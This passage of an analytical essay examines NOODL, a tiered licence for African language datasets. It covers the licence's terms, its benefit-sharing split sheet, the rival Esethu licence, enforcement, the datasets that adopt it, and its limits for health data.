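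CIPIT's summary repeats the restriction, but its footnote cites an explanatory document by Okorie's lab. For the definitions, conditions and termination rules, CIPIT cites numbered sections of the licence. The conditions it lists from the licence cover attribution, share-alike and benefits, but not where users may sell. The most likely explanation is that the drafters intended or considered a market limit, but that the licence's text does not impose one.

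It remains somewhat unclear whether the licence allows local sales. Tarkowski rules out a "general" restriction, but not necessarily a narrow one, and Okorie and Omino are describing a licence they wrote themselves. A provider could settle this by stating beside the dataset whether local sales are allowed. Until then, a start-up that plans to sell locally should get the provider's answer in writing.

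The restriction would keep communities from paying for products made with their own data, which Okorie and Marivate feared would happen with MakerereNLP. But it would also hurt the start-ups that NOODL is supposed to help. Masana, the data scientist in the translation-tool vignette, could not sell a Setswana tool to Setswana speakers, who are nearly all of its likely customers. Okorie and Omino say that users in richer countries have "the same obligation", which may mean that foreign companies could not sell in Botswana either. If it does not, a foreign company that had provided a benefit could sell there while Masana could not, which would be worse for local developers than CC BY.

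### Whether a trained model is adapted material

Share-alike and the location check apply to adapted material, which CIPIT defines as anything derived from the dataset and modified in a way that needs the provider's permission. A corrected, translated or relabelled version clearly fits this definition, but a trained model may not. Training adjusts the numbers that make up the model, which usually contains no readable copy of the data afterwards, although models can memorise some examples.

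The definition doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on what needs permission under each country's copyright law. Okorie and Omino extend share-alike to "modifications or adaptations or derivatives" without saying whether a model is one of these. A provider who wants models to stay under NOODL would do well to say so explicitly, though a court might still find that copyright doesn't give the provider the power to require it.

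If a model is adapted material, a developer who shares it must put it under NOODL and check where the recipients are. If it is not, the developer can license it to anyone. Even under the stricter reading, share-alike applies only when somebody shares the material, so it does not cover a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access over the internet. Tarkowski recalls that free software had the same problem, and that its advocates wrote the GNU Affero General Public License to deal with it. CIPIT lists no similar term in NOODL.

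The duty to provide a benefit is more certain because it arises from using the dataset. Training a model is a use, whatever the status of the resulting model.

### Four users of one dataset

Suppose a cooperative in Kisumu releases recordings of Luo speech under NOODL and asks users from high-income countries for $10,000. The cooperative and the sum are invented.

A Nairobi start-up can train a speech recogniser on the cooperative's recordings without paying. If it publishes a cleaned-up version of them, it must credit the cooperative, release that version under NOODL and control who downloads the files. Tarkowski reads the licence as letting the start-up sell the recogniser in Kenya, but Okorie and Omino read it as requiring the start-up to find customers in richer countries. If the founders registered the company in the United States to attract investors, as many African founders do, the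 cooperative might reasonably question whether it counts as a Kenyan user.

**A US company** must pay the $10,000 before it trains anything, even for research. It then has much the same permission as the start-up. Nothing in Tarkowski's account of the text stops it from charging Kenyan schools a high price for the product. If the cooperative cares more about access for local schools than about money, it could ask for free access for them as the benefit.

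**The company's Accra office** is the hardest case. Ghana is a developing country and not a high-income one. But if the office is a branch, the American company is the user and owes the money. A subsidiary registered in Ghana is a separate legal person and has a better claim to the free terms. It would still have to check the recipient's location before sending the recordings to California, and the parent would owe the benefit before using them. But the subsidiary could train a model in Accra and send only the model. If a model is not adapted material, the parent may get most of what it wanted for free. The cooperative could argue that the subsidiary was acting for the parent, but it would have to know about the arrangement and prove it.

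A Chinese laboratory gets the same terms as the Nairobi start-up. It must give credit and share alike but does not have to provide any benefit, however much computing power it has. Okorie and Omino object to the same equal treatment in standard licences.

### The split sheet

Once a company pays, the people who made the dataset have to divide the money. Okorie and Omino offer a form for this, the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, which accompanies the licence. Okorie explains its origin in *Participatory research and joint authorship/production of African datasets*, a September 2024 post on The IPKat blog. Songwriters use split sheets to record who worked on a song, what each person did and what percentage each one owns. Everyone signs, and the shares must add up to 100%.

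Okorie writes that without such a record, royalties would probably be split equally among all the contributors, or one person or organisation might take everything. The same risk applies to datasets, which may involve translators, speakers, reviewers and programmers. CIPIT adds that the sheet helps with attribution, because a long list of contributors can discourage users from crediting anyone. It advises contributors to agree on the percentages at the outset. Okorie says songwriters hand out the sheet before recording but fill in the percentages when the composition is complete. That may suit datasets better, because nobody knows at the start how many sentences each person will record.

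In this invented example, the Kisumu cooperative divides the US company's $10,000 among 46 people:

| Contributor | Work | Share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atieno | Ran the project and wrote the sentences | 25% | $2,500 |
| 40 speakers | Read the sentences aloud | 40% | $4,000, or $100 each |
| 4 reviewers | Checked the recordings | 20% | $2,000, or $500 each |
| Ouma | Built the recording app | 15% | $1,500 |

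The speakers each receive less under this sheet than the $217 or so that an equal division would have given them. They might also have received nothing, since the law may not treat someone who reads out another person's sentences as an author. The sheet lets people see the division and object to it, but it cannot ensure that the division is fair, particularly if Atieno proposes the figures and the speakers don't know what the data is worth.

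Okorie says that a split sheet is neither a licence nor a copyright agreement. The company owes its $10,000 to the cooperative as dataset provider, so the speakers would be wise to have a separate contract that obliges the cooperative to pay them. Percentages also work best for dividing money. If the company offered computing time or two university scholarships instead, the 46 contributors would need another way to decide who gets them.

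## Objections, rival licences and the evidence so far

### The case for full openness

Supporters of full openness think anyone should be able to use a dataset without asking its owner. Their first argument is that asking takes time. Under CC BY or CC0, the owner gives permission once, in advance, on terms that researchers around the world already know, so someone who wants twenty small datasets can download them all in an afternoon. If each dataset had its own benefit requirement, a researcher in a rich country might have to find and negotiate with twenty providers, and would probably drop the smallest languages first.

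They also worry that NOODL's share-alike condition makes it harder to combine small datasets. Nobody could merge a NOODL dataset with MakerereNLP and publish the result, since MakerereNLP's CC BY-SA licence doesn't allow the extra duty that NOODL places on users in rich countries. The problem has already affected *Mafoko*, which brings together 25,189 South African terminology entries under NOODL. Its compilers had to leave a robotics glossary under CC BY-NC-SA because the two licences are incompatible. The glossary has only 100 entries, so the effect was small in this case.

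Open data can also reach people its makers never thought of. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes a speech collection that covers Dholuo, Acholi, Akan and other African languages. Google says its partners keep ownership of the data they collected, and the open licence makes the recordings available to researchers everywhere. On this view, a professor in Toronto who studies Luo vowels takes nothing from Luo speakers and may produce something they can use.

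The objection in principle is that new licence conditions restrict data that should be a shared resource. One licence with a special condition does little harm, but if every community wrote its own, the shared data would be split into collections with different rules. Tarkowski reports that advocates of openness raised this objection with NOODL's creators early on.

Some people appeal to African traditions to argue for openness. At a 2025 session of the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum, Elikplim Sabblah, who advises on AI in Ghana for the German development agency GIZ, said that proverbs and stories belong to the community rather than to any owner, and concluded that data and models should be "open access to all" (IGF, *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems*, 2025). Sabblah also supported alternative licences such as NOODL. But the idea of community ownership could equally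 support Okorie, because what belongs to a community need not be free to outsiders.

### Okorie and Omino's reply

Okorie and Omino accept much of this. They agree that standard open licences are legally clear and make data easy to find and reuse across borders, and that another licence adds to a confusing number of choices. But they don't think this justifies keeping an unfair arrangement, and they propose guidance for dataset owners, tools for checking whether licences are compatible, and standard conditions of exchange.

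On enclosure, they argue that a licence with extra duties for some users "may still be open insofar as some access and use is permitted". This definition is too broad, since it would count a paid subscription that anyone can buy as open. Tarkowski gives a better answer by pointing out that Creative Commons already offers licences that bar commercial use or adaptation. People who accept those as part of the commons can't reject NOODL just for having a condition, though they can still object to one that depends on where the user lives.

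The more substantial reply is that equal access favours large companies over local ones. At the IGF session, Omino said that a free-for-all makes it harder for local companies to invest in language data and models, because the market "will thoroughly thrash them". Tarkowski adds that a large company can combine an open African dataset with data and computing power that local firms lack, and so reach African customers first. This is plausible, but neither gives an example of a local product that failed for this reason.

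Omino also denies that the communities want to close their data. Tarkowski quotes Omino as saying that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". One case suggests that the alternative to a conditional licence is sometimes no release at all. According to *The Esethu Framework*, a project in Namibia's Oshiwambo language produced more than 5,000 sentences with English translations but did not release them, because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who made them. NOODL would increase access to a dataset like that, but would reduce access to one that its makers would otherwise have released under CC BY.

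Creative Commons has moved some way towards its critics. At the July 2025 workshop it presented CC Signals, a planned system that would let data owners attach machine-readable requests to their data, such as asking AI developers to contribute to the community. CIPIT reports that participants asked how anyone would enforce the signals, and that Sarah Pearson of Creative Commons looked to technical standards rather than an extension of copyright. Omino sits on a Creative Commons board, so the two sides are closer than the talk of enclosure suggests.

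### Lelapa AI's Esethu licence

Other critics accept unequal terms but object to how NOODL groups countries. During consultation on the licence, people from Lelapa AI argued that it should distinguish Africa from the rest of the world, because some developing countries have far more power than others. Lelapa later published its own licence, which it says was inspired by NOODL and a Māori data licence.

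The Esethu licence has two parts. Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under CC BY-NC-SA. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the licence waives for African entities. A company counts as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The two licences therefore treat several users in opposite ways:

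| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at a Toronto university | Must provide a benefit first | Free |
| Company based in Nairobi, selling a product | No benefit owed | No fee, but needs an agreement |
| Company in Brazil, selling a product | No benefit owed | Pays a fee |
| AI company in China, selling a product | No benefit owed | Pays a fee |
| London company with mainly African shareholders | Must provide a benefit first | No fee, but needs an agreement |

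Esethu is better aimed at the inequality Okorie describes, at least for research and for China. It imposes no requirements on academics, who seldom earn money from a dataset. But Brazilian start-ups are worse off under it, and African start-ups must ask permission before selling anything. The shareholding test also has odd results. A Kenyan start-up that moves its headquarters to the United States and sells a large stake to an American investor could lose its exemption, while a foreign company's subsidiary with its own headquarters in Accra might qualify.

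Under Esethu's commercial agreement, all proceeds must pay for more data in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, another African language. Speakers benefit through paid recording work, but those who made the first recordings get no share of later fees unless the project hires them again. NOODL's split sheet would let them claim a percentage.

Lelapa and its partners tested the approach on ten hours of isiXhosa speech. The project paid eight speakers to read passages from a South African government magazine. Training on these recordings cut an existing system's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0% on a 40-minute test set from two speakers. This suggests that the data is useful, but it is not evidence that companies will pay for it.

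*The Esethu Framework* projects that licence income will start at 1% of the dataset's initial cost per month and grow by 20% each quarter, while the dataset grows from 10 hours to 893 within a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because income on those terms adds up to about 16% of the initial cost over twelve months, which would buy fewer than two more hours at the original price. The projection must assume far cheaper recording or far more income. The paper reports no fees received.

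Marivate, who co-founded Lelapa, is connected to both licences. Marivate is an author of the Esethu paper, gave input to NOODL, and is the first author of *Mafoko*, which uses NOODL. Lelapa would gain commercially from a rule that charges its foreign competitors and exempts African firms. Helping African firms is the rule's stated purpose, so this gain is no reason to reject it, but it makes evidence from projects unconnected to Marivate or Lelapa more valuable.

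*Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* describes a simpler arrangement for NaijaVoices, a collection of more than 1,800 hours of speech in Nigerian languages. Research use is free, while commercial users make agreements that send support back to the communities. The terms depend on how the data is used, so nobody has to decide whether a company is African. Deshni Govender, who works on GIZ's FAIR Forward AI programme, said at the IGF session that extraction often happens within African countries, under the guise of open collaboration. The NaijaVoices terms cover this too, whereas NOODL and Esethu both give favourable terms to a Lagos company that exploits a poor rural community.

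### Tracing data after release

All these licences depend on the provider finding out when someone breaks them. Okorie and Omino write that once a dataset is public, owners may be unable to trace people who ignore the terms, "let alone proceed against" them. They list enforcement of NOODL as a subject for further research.

If a foreign company trained a speech recogniser on NOODL recordings without providing a benefit, the provider would have to learn that the company had a copy, show that it used the copy, and then pursue it, probably in a foreign court. Showing use is especially hard because a speech recogniser produces text, so its users never hear the recordings. *Mafoko* describes another use that would be difficult to detect, in which software looks up relevant terms and adds them to the instructions for a language model. This roughly doubled one measure of translation quality on a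 small test. A company could do this on its own servers, and outsiders would see only better translations.

Okorie and Omino also criticise standard open licences for leaving owners unable to prove their losses. NOODL could help if the provider names a price, since the price shows what the user should have paid. A general request for partnership gives a court much less basis for calculating the loss.

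Controlling the download is more promising. On the Mozilla Foundation's Mozilla Data Collective, uploaders can approve requests before a download begins. Mozilla has also announced a payment system under which uploaders set a price and receive the whole licence fee, while the buyer pays Mozilla a further 5%. A provider that uses these controls at least knows who has the first copies, and can ask for the benefit before releasing the data. *Mafoko* is on GitHub, Zenodo and Hugging Face, which makes it easy to find but leaves its compilers with little idea of who uses it.

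Gated access requires all users, including Africans, to ask for permission, which open licences had made unnecessary. It also does not stop an approved user from passing the files on or breaking the terms in private.

Okorie and Omino therefore want government bodies to set and enforce a standard that all AI developers must follow when using other people's datasets. *Rethinking Ownership, Authorship, and Value Creation in Intellectual Property Policy*, a 2026 policy brief from Omino's centre, CIPIT, recommends that African governments endorse tiered licences with benefit sharing as a regulatory standard. At the IGF session, Govender suggested that the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of plants, animals and other genetic resources, could serve as a model.

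A standard would help most if it made developers disclose their training data, because communities would no longer have to detect misuse from outside. A government with power over the developer would still have to enforce it. Kenya can regulate products sold in Kenya, but has little control over a company that trains a model in California and sells it elsewhere. If governments did require disclosure by law, communities would depend much less on the wording of a licence.

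### DhoNam and the other NOODL datasets

The best-documented use of NOODL is DhoNam, a collection of Dholuo speech. It came out of a Mozilla pilot to find alternatives to CC0, the licence on Common Voice, Mozilla's crowdsourced speech project. Maseno University's *Common Voice* explains that communities with a history of exploitation may have little interest in giving their data to foreign technology companies for no economic return. The university brought Dholuo speakers, linguists, lawyers and AI researchers together to discuss a community licence.

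A researcher on the project said at the IGF session that people at first saw little at stake, because Dholuo was "just my language". Their interest grew once the team explained what AI could do with Dholuo and how their children might benefit. Community representatives, supported by CIPIT and the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, then helped choose the licence and settled on NOODL. Contributors had to agree to the licence and the intended use before taking part. Between October and November 2025, 59 speakers recorded 51 hours of sentences on subjects such as farming, health and the news.

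This was a more careful process than the one in Okorie's vignette, where the funder simply applied CC0. But it was a weak test of whether communities prefer NOODL. Omino, who helped create the licence, facilitated the workshop, and Omino's centre advised the representatives. In a fairer test, advisers with no stake in the result would present several licences, including CC BY and a non-commercial one.

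The community's wishes do seem to have shaped the benefits it asks for. Omino said at the IGF session that the communities consulted wanted something lasting that everyone could share, and that royalties didn't quite fit. The benefits requested in DhoNam's data sheet are language-learning tools, translation software, scholarships and community projects that create jobs, with no amounts specified.

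Tarkowski wrote in April 2026 that NOODL had been applied to a single dataset. That was an undercount. *Mafoko* adopted it in 2025, and two more datasets followed in January 2026:

- **Mada narratives.** The Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Mada Narratives* (2026) contains about 17 oral stories from Cameroon, which missionaries prompted people to tell in the 1960s and 1970s. The Mozilla Data Collective also lists a Mada-French parallel corpus from the same institute under NOODL.
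- **Ugandan radio.** Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) offers more than 350 short clips from four stations in northern Uganda. They are in English, though Amara Hub plans to add Acholi, Lango and other languages.

These providers don't all follow the licence they chose. NOODL lets users in developing countries modify and share a dataset, but the Mada data sheet limits the stories to research and forbids copying, modification and generative AI without permission. DhoNam's data sheet forbids resharing the dataset. Amara Hub says that its clips are for non-commercial use and that the original audio still belongs to the broadcasters, so it may be unable to grant all the rights NOODL gives users. Users can't easily tell whether the licence or the data sheet applies. The providers may want control over their data more than they want NOODL's particular terms.

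The data sheets and papers for these datasets record no benefit from a user in a rich country. Most of these documents came out with the data, before any user could have provided a benefit, so this is weak evidence that NOODL has failed, but it does mean the licence's main promise is still untested in public.

The Dholuo community's bargaining position is also weak. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo speech under CC0, of which volunteers have validated 30. WAXAL and KenCorpus also include Dholuo. DhoNam has more speakers than the Common Voice collection, and a company might value its seven reviewers' checks, but the company could start work without it. NOODL would give a community more leverage if its data were not available elsewhere.

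Even people who agree with Okorie do not always choose NOODL. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a South African speech dataset, warns that standard licences can undermine community ownership and praises NOODL and Esethu, but it uses CC BY to promote open access. Familiarity probably helps the older licences too. Tarkowski notes that CC BY and CC0 have had two decades of publicity, whereas a NOODL provider has to define benefits and maintain a relationship with users, and ideally has a trusted institution to manage access. These demands are a lot for a small volunteer group, and they are hard to reconcile with Okorie and Omino's aim of a licence as simple as the standard ones.

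### The records of 249 projects

Any licence, open or tiered, depends on the licensor having the necessary permissions for the data. Okorie's lab compiled a dataset on the legal practices of 249 African NLP projects, and in 2026 several pairs of Pretoria students analysed it. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Gordon and Madekufamba (2026) rated 57% of the projects as medium risk and 37% as high risk. They found that unclear permissions, ambiguous licences and missing legal justification often occurred together.

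Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026), in a project with the same title, scored each project on its copyright status, the clarity of its licence, its legal basis for using material, and whether anyone had analysed the intellectual property. They rated 144 projects as medium risk, 60 as high and 45 as low. Their high-risk share of 24% is well below the 37% in the other analysis. Ngobeni and Hailu (2026) combined 38 legal variables into a weighted score from 0 to 8 and again put most projects in the medium and high groups.

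The three analyses agree that poor documentation is common, but they all use the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate surveys. The size of the high-risk group depends heavily on the scoring rule. Kolobe and Monyebodi also trained a model that predicted their ratings well, with a score of 0.88 out of 1. This shows that the ratings follow a pattern in the data, but not that projects rated high-risk are more likely to end up in court. "Risk" here means gaps in the legal record, so a poorly documented project may still have had every permission it needed. Even a project with a clear licence may have copied material unlawfully.

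Gordon and Madekufamba found that a project's funding source and commercial plans were the strongest predictors of clear licensing, while where its authors were based made little difference. This fits Okorie's view that funders greatly influence licences. It also suggests that African and foreign teams have similar trouble with paperwork, and a new licence cannot fix that. If a project never obtained permission for its source texts, licensing the result under NOODL gives users no more security than CC BY would.

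### Health data and consent

Okorie's published case for NOODL is about language and, in the Mkulima vignette, farming, but Okorie has allowed that other fields may need different terms. Okorie and Omino write that geography and economic development are only one basis for setting different terms, and that in some cases it would be better to license "different kinds of datasets" differently. They do not discuss medical records. Tarkowski reports that people consulted about NOODL, whom he does not name, suggested that health datasets might need different terms from language datasets.

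That suggestion is reasonable because a hospital's scans and doctors' notes reveal something about each patient, who could lose a job or a marriage if the records leaked. DhoNam includes sentences about healthcare, but a speaker who reads out a sentence about malaria reveals nothing about their own health. The main question for patient data is whether the patient agreed to the use or the law allows it without agreement, and how much a foreign company should pay comes after that.

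NOODL cannot settle the main question because it does not cover privacy rights. If a Nairobi hospital compiled 5,000 chest scans with notes and released them under NOODL, it could license its own rights in the collection but not the patients' rights. An American company could pay the hospital, meet every condition of the licence, and still have no lawful basis for using the records. Standard open licences have the same gap.

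Some of NOODL's terms would make matters worse for medical records. Users in developing countries could pass the files to one another without the hospital checking who the recipients were or how securely they would store the data. The hospital also could not recall scans from compliant users if a patient withdrew consent. At the IGF session, Omino said that communities should be able to reclaim their data and take it elsewhere. An irrevocable licence does not allow this, even for speech data.

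A hospital would do better to keep the records on a secure system, give named researchers access after an ethics review, and have each sign a contract that limits what the records can be used for and requires deletion. The contract could also include benefit sharing.
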